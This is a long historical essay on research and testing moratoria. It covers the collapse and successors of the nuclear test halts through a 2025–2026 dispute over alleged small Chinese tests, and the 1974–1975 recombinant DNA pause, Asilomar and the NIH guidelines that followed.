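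Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, who helped design the Tsar Bomba, call it "a one-time demonstration of force" that never had any military significance. They were probably right about that bomb, which was too large to fit inside the aircraft that carried it. But Khrushchev did not need the 58 other explosions in the Soviet test series to frighten the West, and most of them tested smaller devices that were more likely to become usable weapons.

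### What the Americans knew

American intelligence agencies correctly judged in April 1961 that the Soviet Union was probably not testing in secret. But that judgment was little help in predicting what a government might do openly once it had decided to accept the political damage.

American officials had some warning. Khrushchev had told McCloy that summer that he would need to test a 100-megaton bomb to find out whether the design worked. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the government also learned of the announcement through intelligence channels before TASS broadcast it, and began drafting a reply. The White House issued the reply about two hours after the broadcast. But Washington does not seem to have known that Khrushchev had given the order in July.

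Kennedy later accused the Soviet Union of secretly preparing to test for many months while it negotiated. Khrushchev had said in 1958 that preparing a test series took exactly a year. But Adamsky and Smirnov recall in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that they and their colleagues began preparing about six weeks before the announcement, and started on the giant bomb in mid-July.

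Both accounts could be largely true. Weapon design had continued during the halt, and a laboratory with three years of untested designs could have chosen dozens of them quickly. The giant bomb used a casing left over from a project abandoned in the 1950s. The test sites must also have been in good enough condition to handle nearly one shot a day. So the final preparations might have taken weeks, although they depended on years of work. None of that work broke a promise, and Eisenhower's own statement of December 1959 had said that the United States would continue weapon research and development.

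### The American reply

On 3 September Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed that the three powers stop atmospheric tests at once, without inspection, and gave Khrushchev until 9 September to answer. France dissociated itself from their statement, according to the State Department's *September 1961*, a list of diplomatic documents. Khrushchev refused. On 5 September, before the deadline, Kennedy had ordered American tests to resume, but only in laboratories and underground, where they would produce no fallout. The first took place on 15 September.

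The United States could restart this quickly only because it began with whatever was ready. The Atomic Energy Commission had small underground shots to offer, and the White House worried that they would look feeble next to the Soviet series. Wellerstein reports that Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, persuaded Kennedy not to attempt larger ones immediately. The first tests were poorly instrumented and taught the scientists little. In July and August, engineers had listed the cables they needed, but nobody seems to have told them to buy any until September.

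Atmospheric testing took much longer to resume. According to the State Department's *October 1961*, Seaborg wrote to Rusk on 7 October to oppose another moratorium without controls, and two days later the Pentagon asked Kennedy to approve a comprehensive test programme. The new series began in the Pacific on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet shot. Its more than 30 explosions totalled about 40 megatons, less than the Soviet Union's largest single test.

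Part of the delay in resuming American atmospheric tests was deliberate, since Kennedy disliked fallout and wanted to give a treaty another chance. But much of it occurred because the American testing organization had lost many of its specialists during the halt. By the time the United States tested in the atmosphere again, Soviet scientists had been studying the results of their own tests for almost six months.

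A notice period would have helped only partly. If the Soviet Union had been required to give three months' notice, as under the 1936 naval treaty, its first test would have come at the end of November. The United States, preparing at the pace it actually did, would still have been five months behind. A notice period fully protects a party only if it is at least as long as the time that party needs to resume testing.

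Early in 1962 Kennedy proposed another remedy. Time reported that he would demand inspection for test preparations as well as for tests. Preparations were much harder to check. Inspectors could look for a secret test by visiting the site of a suspicious tremor, but to find preparations they would have to examine laboratories, where designing a weapon for the stockpile looks much like designing one for a test. The Soviet Union had refused 20 inspections a year and was unlikely to accept this.

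### The treaty that left out underground tests

The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 while they continued to argue about inspections. In late 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three inspections a year and said that each country should rely on its own instruments. At the end of 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev suggested that he might accept two or three after all. The United States had reduced its demand from 20 a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5.

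The two sides were now only two or three inspections apart, but Khrushchev would go no further, and Kennedy had to consider the Senate. The American demand rested partly on faulty 1959 seismic figures from the Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests. The unit had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that the error took years to come to light.

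The solution had been available since April 1959, when Eisenhower offered to ban atmospheric tests and leave the rest for later. Khrushchev rejected that offer and similar ones until late spring 1963. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Within weeks American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty, which their governments signed in Moscow on 5 August.

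The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permitted underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Because each party could detect most of the forbidden tests from outside, the treaty needed no control posts or inspectors. The treaty did little for disarmament. Underground testing became routine, and according to the National Security Archive overview, the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals. But it dealt with fallout, the main reason the public had objected to testing.

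The treaty also had exit terms, which the moratorium had lacked. A party could withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States tested vigorously underground, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. To stay ready, one weapons laboratory developed bomb casings that Wellerstein describes, so that aircraft could drop experimental warheads if testing resumed. One casing was too large to fit inside a B-52 bomber. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

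### Which explanation fits

The French tests are the weakest explanation for the collapse. The Soviet Union tolerated them for a year and a half, and offered concessions after the first. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and together exploded more than 70 bombs in the atmosphere in the years that followed, but none of the three original parties withdrew. A party can use an outside power's tests as a good excuse to leave, especially when the trigger is loosely worded, even if the tests are not much of a reason for its decision.

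Poor verification explains American behavior better than Soviet behavior. The Soviet Union, which claimed not to fear secret tests, publicly ended the moratorium while the United States, which did fear them, was still observing it. Neither side had been caught cheating. Still, the moratorium might not have lasted much longer even if Khrushchev had waited. After the Vienna summit, American officials were already looking for a way out, partly because they could not rule out Soviet cheating. The dispute over inspection also prevented a treaty that might have replaced the moratorium.

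A treaty would probably have forced Khrushchev to give notice and made leaving more damaging for him, but it seems less likely to have stopped him. By September he was telling Nehru that a ban would only be "a sleeping pill" for the public while weapons production continued. Japan had signed a treaty with the other naval powers and still left when it no longer wanted the limits. The lack of a treaty mainly explains why the United States had only two days between the announcement and the first explosion.

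The Berlin crisis best explains the timing. Khrushchev decided to resume testing after the Vienna summit and before the Berlin Wall went up, when he was raising the pressure on the West in other ways. Seismic detection had not changed that summer. The evidence is circumstantial, since he gave different reasons to different audiences and no record of his private reasoning has settled the matter. His wish for better weapons fits this explanation, because a leader who expected a confrontation and knew he had few missiles had more reason to want tests that summer than in 1958.

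The two sides' uneven readiness then made resuming more attractive to Khrushchev. He had other reasons to want tests, and there is no sign that he timed them to exploit the state of American cables and staffing. But he could expect to test for months before the United States could reply in kind. He had sought a similar advantage in 1958, when he announced a halt just after a Soviet test series. He would have gained much less by going first if the Americans had been able to begin a full series within weeks.

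However, readiness is hard to build into an agreement. A country that keeps its test crews and sites ready may look as if it is planning to leave. Letting the crews disperse shows that it means to stay, but puts it at a disadvantage if its rival leaves. The United States let its crews disperse during the moratorium, and after 1963 it paid to keep them ready.

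## Test moratoria since 1992

The superpowers kept testing underground after 1963. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began another halt to Soviet tests and asked the United States to join him. He first planned to stop until the end of the year, then extended the halt to March 1986, and then promised not to test until the next American test. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, that test came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the next day that the halt was over, but after the Chernobyl reactor accident later that month, Gorbachev extended it again.

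The Reagan administration showed no interest in joining Gorbachev's moratorium. A White House spokesman said the Soviet announcement would not change the American test schedule, because the country needed tests for its security (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*). Gorbachev had also shown in April that he would not act on his own trigger, so the United States could benefit from Soviet restraint while continuing to test. In December 1986 senior officials advised the Soviet leadership to end the moratorium. In a secret paper, translated by the Wilson Center (1986), they claimed that it had been politically valuable but counted 23 American tests while it lasted. The Soviet Union said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

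### A law with a release clause

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was continuing a new halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev had declared in October 1991, and France had suspended its tests. That summer the House of Representatives added a one-year testing moratorium to a spending bill. The moratorium would end early if the former Soviet Union tested. President George H. W. Bush's administration strongly objected in a *Statement of Administration Policy*, arguing that underground tests kept the American deterrent credible and that a halt would delay safety improvements to weapons.

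The safety argument also worried senators. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana told them that most American warheads lacked modern safety features, such as high explosive that is nearly impossible to set off by accident, and put summaries of 32 nuclear weapon accidents into the record. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell therefore offered a compromise on 3 August, printed in full in the Congressional Record. It banned all tests until July 1993, then allowed up to 15 over the next three years or so, mostly of warheads that had received new safety features. Before testing, the president had to send Congress a report that included a plan for a worldwide test ban by 30 September 1996, then wait 90 days, during which Congress could block the tests. The compromise banned all American tests after that September.

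The senators' text had no exception to the final ban, but the law that Bush reluctantly signed in October did. It barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". This exception was much cruder than the naval escalator clauses. Any foreign state could trigger it with a single test of any size, and it would remove the whole prohibition rather than raise a limit. The law did not define a nuclear test. The exception would allow the government to test again but not require it to.

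The 1992 law also made restraint the default. Eisenhower's halt had expired on a fixed date, but under the 1992 law the permission to test would expire, and testing would not resume unless another country tested and the president then decided to respond.

### Triggers that nobody pulled

President Clinton extended the initial halt in July 1993, on condition that no other country tested, and said he would prepare to resume if one did. China tested on 5 October. The release clause did not yet apply, so only Clinton's own condition was relevant. He told the Energy Department to get ready to test in 1994, but extended the halt in March of that year.

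President Clinton had good reasons not to resume testing. The 1992 law would have made him wait 90 days and would then have allowed mainly safety tests, which would not have countered China's test. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 40, so one more Chinese test barely altered the balance. Negotiations on a worldwide ban had opened in Geneva in January 1994, and in 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, would decide whether to extend it. Many of them wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing first. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, later said that the halt had contributed significantly to American non-proliferation efforts, according to the Congressional Record of a 1996 debate.

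In August 1995, after France had announced a new series of tests but before it began, Clinton proposed a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. France resumed testing in September and exploded six devices in the Pacific by the following January. The American government expressed regret. In 1996 Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid tried to keep limited testing legal beyond September. The administration replied that their amendment was unnecessary and could derail the Geneva talks, and the Senate rejected it. China carried out its last announced test that July. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, six days before the American law's final ban took effect.

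India met the condition in the release clause on 11 May 1998, when it conducted its first nuclear tests in 24 years. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. Clinton could have replied with American tests, but he instead imposed sanctions under a 1977 law that cut off aid to newly testing states, on India within two days and on Pakistan on 30 May (Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000)). He wanted both countries to stop testing, and American tests would have made that harder to ask for and would not have weakened either country's bomb.

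The release clause has therefore imposed no restraint since May 1998. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, which removed another reason for holding back, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The United States still did not test. In December 2025 Congress moved the clause to a new part of the federal code and kept the 1996 date, as the text in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows. Congress thus re-enacted a ban whose release condition other countries had already met. To test, a president would need money from Congress, but not a new foreign test.

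### What replaced explosions

Restraint became easier because American laboratories found ways to maintain their weapons without nuclear tests. Engineers take some warheads apart each year and inspect them for ageing. Scientists simulate explosions on computers and check the results against records of past tests. At the Livermore laboratory in California, lasers squeeze tiny capsules of hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses, as it does in a thermonuclear weapon. Other machines X-ray mock bombs, which contain another heavy metal in place of plutonium, as high explosive crushes them.

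In subcritical experiments, which began in Nevada in 1997, scientists use high explosive on plutonium but arrange it so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can start. The negotiators of the 1996 treaty understood it to ban any explosion with such a reaction (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Under that understanding, the treaty permits subcritical experiments but would have banned the hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961.

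This work costs billions of dollars a year, but the military gives up little by not testing. Jill Hruby, a former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, says very small tests would yield extra information but are not needed, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The halt also protects an American advantage, since the United States has data from far more tests than China. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and could catch up. The Pentagon said much the same about the Soviet Union in 1958. Because China has less data, it has more to gain from testing than the United States does, which is one reason to take the suspicion of secret Chinese tests seriously.

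### What the monitoring network can detect

In February 2026, the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, was already running 307 of the 337 monitoring facilities planned under the treaty. Some stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. The Geneva experts of 1958 had hoped for a threshold of five kilotons, ten times as high. Seismologists can identify smaller explosions near old test sites, where they can compare a new signal with records of past explosions. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that this method could reveal underground tests of a few tons.

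North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, shows how the network identifies a small explosion. More than 20 seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 4. Analysts used the different times at which the waves reached each station to locate the source in the mountains of the country's north-east. The waves that push and pull the ground were strong compared with those that shake it sideways, as expected from an explosion. But several hundred tons of ordinary explosive could have caused the same tremor.

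Proof that North Korea's first test was nuclear came two weeks later, when a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear fission produces. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in rock. Half of any xenon-133 decays in just over five days, so only about a sixth of the gas would have been left. Analysts traced the winds back and found that a release from the test site would have reached Yellowknife at about that time. Outside estimates put the yield at less than a kiloton. The network has since detected all five of North Korea's later tests.

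If a test leaks no gas, seismic signals may not be enough to confirm it, and the treaty provides for on-site inspections. These cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not ratified or have withdrawn their ratification, including the United States, China and Russia. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Elena Chernenko (2026) of the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

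### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. It promised not to test as long as the United States did not, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian news report. Russia still runs its 32 monitoring stations and sends their data to Vienna, which helps others check on it. But it has given up its legal commitment, and its restraint now depends openly on American behaviour.

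On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" (as quoted by the Hoover Institution). His officials explained this differently. Vice President J. D. Vance said that weapons sometimes needed testing to ensure they worked, while Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke of subcritical experiments, which the United States was already doing. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that the United States would not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere but would follow the standard set by China and Russia. ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* reported that he gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

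The standard is in dispute. American officials concluded in 2021 that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small tests that broke the treaty's rule. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, another State Department official, accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide its explosions. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was using it as a pretext to resume tests. Russia also denies testing.

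The CTBTO's records confirm part of the American account. Its network detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question, but the CTBTO cannot tell from these data what caused them (CTBTO 2026). The coordinates it gives are nearly 60 kilometres apart, though such weak tremors are hard to locate precisely. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of China's old test site that looked somewhat like an explosion. But it had data from only one good station, and an earthquake could produce a similar signal, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

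Yeaw put the event at magnitude 2.75. A common rule for explosions in hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons. By this rule, an ordinary underground test of that magnitude would have a yield of about 5 tons. Liang cites a National Academies study that found decoupling in rock might weaken the signal 20 to 40 times, so a hidden explosion could have been 100 to 200 tons. The 70-fold reduction in the 1966 salt test would allow almost 400 tons. The rule comes from much larger explosions, so these figures could be off several-fold. Still, they suggest that the American charge is physically possible, though a small earthquake would also fit the signal.

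The National Academies study judged that tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple, low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who supports American testing, repeats the charges against both countries in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026). The public evidence is too weak to establish these charges. If they are true, the United States is keeping a promise that its rivals are breaking, but even then it would gain little by copying tests that its own experts say it does not need.

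A secret test is also hard to match. In 1930 a naval power could match its partner's increase ton for ton because the partner had to announce the figure. China has announced nothing, so the United States would have to guess the yield it was matching, and an announced American test would give Russia a clear reason to resume. China and Russia could probably restart quickly, whereas the United States has made few serious preparations, according to The New York Times' *Trump’s call to resume nuclear testing after decades*. The United States was in a similar position in 1961. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, instead proposes technical talks among the five main nuclear powers on ways to reassure each other about activity at their old test sites (Kimball 2025).

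The American government has so far done more to prepare for nuclear testing than to resume it. NNSA and the military command in charge of nuclear forces have both said there is no technical or military need to test. Yet the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* reports that an internal NNSA plan from February 2026 calls for carrying out Trump's order before the end of 2028. On 30 September, NNSA set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the agency wanted to learn to detect the kind of hidden test that China is accused of conducting.

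On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised at a summit in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). By late November no government had announced a return to explosive testing, and the last independently confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017.

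## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–1975

In July 1974, biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments while they waited for evidence about a danger, whereas the governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons were watching one another. The biologists' halt lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms using the enzyme EcoRI, which cuts DNA at a specific short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut this way can stick together, and another enzyme seals the join. To copy a foreign gene, a scientist inserts it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that replicates inside bacteria, and puts the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply.

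### An experiment that Berg gave up

Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped from a laboratory might spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger when Pollack telephoned him but suspended the work that winter, by which time Mertz had already decided to drop it.

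Berg lost his lead by stopping alone. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), continued because they worked with genes from bacteria rather than tumour viruses. They copied recombinant plasmids in *E. coli* in March 1973. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg learned of that experiment only after it had succeeded, and was upset.

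Boyer announced the first results at a scientific meeting in June 1973. Audience members realized that almost anyone could now join almost any two kinds of DNA, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy gave the job to Berg. The *Time* article *DOOMSDAY* reports that some scientists now requesting plasmids wanted to try the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled that he was "really shocked."

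### The letter

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment. The first was constructing plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have. This included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics, unless those combinations already existed in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

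The signatories urged caution, but not a halt, in joining animal DNA to plasmids. They warned that many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, and that scientists should not undertake such work "lightly". Morrow's frog experiment had been of this kind. This work was also the most promising commercially, since bacteria carrying a human gene might one day make insulin. The halt therefore left much valuable research open. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written for an institute concerned with risks from AI, the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

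The letter contains two versions of the condition for ending the halt. Near the beginning, the signatories ask for a delay until scientists have evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading. The version at the end is much easier to meet, because it asks for a delay until scientists have made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the outstanding questions. The signatories don't set a threshold or say who would decide whether it had been met, but they ask for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a likely end date.

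Neither version released a laboratory from the pause if another went ahead with the experiments. Rivalry still mattered, as Berg had discovered when he stopped alone. Cohen, Boyer and several other leaders in the field signed the letter together, so they postponed the experiments at the same time.

### Asilomar

The Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975 with about 140 scientists, a few lawyers and more than a dozen reporters. One of its main purposes was to decide whether to end the existing moratorium, though accounts sometimes credit the conference with starting it.

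Very little new evidence had arrived. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues acknowledged in their draft report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult". Little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and even less about how foreign DNA would affect their survival. On the stricter reading of the 1974 letter, the halt could end only because scientists had better ways to contain the organisms. Some of these methods were unfinished, since researchers were still developing the weakened bacteria on which the plan relied.

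The organisers' solution was to match containment to the estimated risk and revise the match as knowledge improved. They proposed four levels of containment, and kept some experiments on hold:

| Containment | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates spray | DNA from cold-blooded animals, in the safest available bacteria |
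| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | Most animal virus DNA; DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | Adding drug resistance to the more virulent human pathogens |
| Still deferred | No available containment judged adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; harmful products grown in more than 10 litres |

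When the moratorium ended, scientists could join virus DNA to plasmids, but for most of this work they had to wait until weakened bacteria were available. Experiments with toxin genes remained prohibited. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, later said that his own experiments were delayed by a couple of years.

### Objections at the conference

Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed regulation. Some participants objected on principle to forbidding any experiment. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms, although the concerns of virologists had dominated the discussion.

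Others objected to the way the organisers reached their conclusions. Berg and his colleagues expected to lose a vote, so they planned to present the report as their own. When Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a vote anyway, the organisers won every point with no more than five or six hands raised against them. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the report as a whole. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer called the conference a nightmare. Two participants also complained that the organisers could still change the text after the vote, or had done so.

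Cohen and Boyer had their own reasons to resent the rules. But the organisers had feared defeat, so it is odd that they won so easily. They may have overestimated the opposition, or some opponents may not have wanted to vote no in front of the field's most senior figures.

On the last evening, the lawyers warned that an injured technician could sue the head of the laboratory, and that an escaped organism could have far worse consequences. Berg told Grace that some scientists "blanched", and that the lawyers' talks dramatically changed the outcome. After that, few people wanted to go home without recommending anything.

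### The guidelines of June 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, took sixteen months to turn the recommendations into rules. In the summer of 1975 an NIH committee produced a draft that many biologists thought too weak, and 48 of them signed a petition against it. The committee then compared three versions before settling on a final one. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

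They set a physical and a biological containment level for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the airlocks and showers that laboratories use for the most dangerous known pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that scientists had tested for safety by feeding it to animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, EK2 required a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

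The rules combined physical and biological containment because weakened bacteria could still survive a large escape. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped, a strain that just met the EK2 standard would leave about 10,000 survivors, and a 10-litre batch would leave about 100,000. The weakened bacteria may also have been less safe than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later found that disabled strains could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*.

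The guidelines were not law. Institutions had to sign an agreement to comply, and NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, so this was a strong threat to universities but not to private companies. Companies nevertheless seem to have followed the rules closely. Berg thought this was because their factories and laboratories were in the middle of towns, where neighbours would have picketed them for breaking the rules.

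The guidelines could also change without an act of Congress. NIH began to relax the rules on genes from higher organisms in late 1978, as scientists came to think the risks were smaller. By 1995, after millions of experiments without a known accident, most such research was unregulated. Scientists had made ending the 1974 moratorium conditional on evidence, but most of that evidence came from experiments they did after lifting it.

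### "Universally observed"

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation among scientists. Both had helped to organise Asilomar, and they cited no evidence for the claim. Berg (2004) used the same words in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The National Library of Medicine also repeats the claim, and Grace relies on Berg and Singer for it as part of her case that informal pressure can work. All four accounts therefore rest on the word of two people who were well placed to hear of a breach but had some reason to be proud of full compliance.

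Nobody inspected laboratories for violations between July 1974 and February 1975. Scientists might have noticed one through gossip, requests for materials or published papers. Word of experiments spread well in this field, as Pollack's telephone call had shown. Publication was an imperfect check, because a scientist could have done an experiment during the halt and published it afterwards without saying exactly when it was done, and secret military laboratories would not have published at all.

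The claim is plausible for the leading university laboratories. The list of postponed experiments was short, the wait was brief, and a violator would have had to trust every technician and student to keep quiet. But a few well-connected people could not have known that the moratorium was "universally" observed. Berg and Singer's testimony shows at most that no violation came to the organisers' attention.

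### The insulin gene at San Francisco

Scientists broke the guidelines that followed. The best-known case occurred at UCSF, where Howard Goodman's laboratory was racing to copy the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, used the plasmid pBR322, which he had obtained from Boyer's laboratory. NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich mistakenly thought approval was enough. According to Yi, who draws on the university's own report, the experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March 1977.

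The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria and showed that one batch contained insulin sequences. It eventually destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid, pMB9, and published in *Science*. Some people suspected that the paper did not describe what had happened, because the scientists had finished the experiment only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9.

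The story came out when a reporter called Boyer about a rumour of a bacterial virus that nobody could kill. The rumour was wrong, but close enough to the truth that the university investigated. *Science* reported the breach later in 1977, and the university sent NIH a formal report in January 1978. The university does not seem to have lost its funding. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that for the young scientists in the insulin race it seemed "almost chic" not to know the NIH rules.

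The breach became an issue in court in the 1990s, when the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over the university's insulin patents. A trial judge held one patent unenforceable, partly because of how the university had described the plasmids. An appeals court reversed that finding in 1997, though it struck down the main claims for other reasons.

Later offenders fared worse. In 1980 Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, resigned after his laboratory cloned a virus without permission. The same year Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. Colleagues or officials, rather than routine inspections, uncovered both cases.

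### Why the halt seems to have held

The field was small, and its leaders knew each other. About 140 people attended the 1973 meeting where Boyer announced his results. But the technique was spreading fast. Berg told Grace that once Mertz had simplified the method, a high school student could have done it with materials anyone could buy. The small size of the community helps explain why the appeal worked in 1974, but the same approach would have become less reliable within a few years.

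Supplying materials gave the moratorium's leaders some control over the research. The most useful plasmid was Cohen's pSC101. In the usual account, Cohen sent it only to scientists who promised not to use it for tumour virus genes or new combinations of drug resistance, and not to pass it on. These terms largely matched the letter's, and they also applied to scientists who had not signed it. But Cohen could not check what recipients did, and a determined laboratory could have found another plasmid. The terms probably worked mainly as a reminder, since breaking them meant breaking a personal promise to a colleague.

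Funders and journals had more power but made no explicit threat. On the day Berg announced the appeal at a press conference, the director of NIH promised prompt action on its recommendations, and NIH later helped pay for Asilomar. *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's own journal all printed the letter. A scientist who ignored it would probably have had trouble winning the next grant or publishing the result, but because this risk went unstated, it is hard to tell how much it mattered. By 1977 NIH had a formal penalty available, but it did not prevent the UCSF breach.

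Fear of the organisms was less widespread than the moratorium might suggest. Berg recalled that most members of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though none would have put it at zero. He was also struck by how readily scientists saw danger in other people's experiments but not in their own. This may have made agreement easier, since each could support a pause that mainly restrained others. Scientists also feared that Congress would legislate if they did nothing, and one of the organisers repeatedly gave this warning at Asilomar.

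The expected length of the halt is a stronger explanation. Since the letter called for a meeting early in 1975, a cheat could hope to gain only a few months on honest rivals. The 1976 guidelines had no such end date, and Ullrich's laboratory made its mistake and kept working while they were in force. But the guidelines were also much more complicated than the letter's request to avoid two types of experiment, and easier to break by accident.

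### The patent

Money is the hardest of these explanations to judge because the chance to profit had already appeared. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, read in *The New York Times* that bacteria might make useful animal proteins. He persuaded a reluctant Cohen that the university should patent the technique. Cohen filed an internal disclosure on 24 June, a month before *Science* published the letter that he and Boyer had signed. Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, during the halt. It had to hurry because US law gave inventors one year after publication to apply, and Cohen and Boyer's first paper had appeared the previous November.

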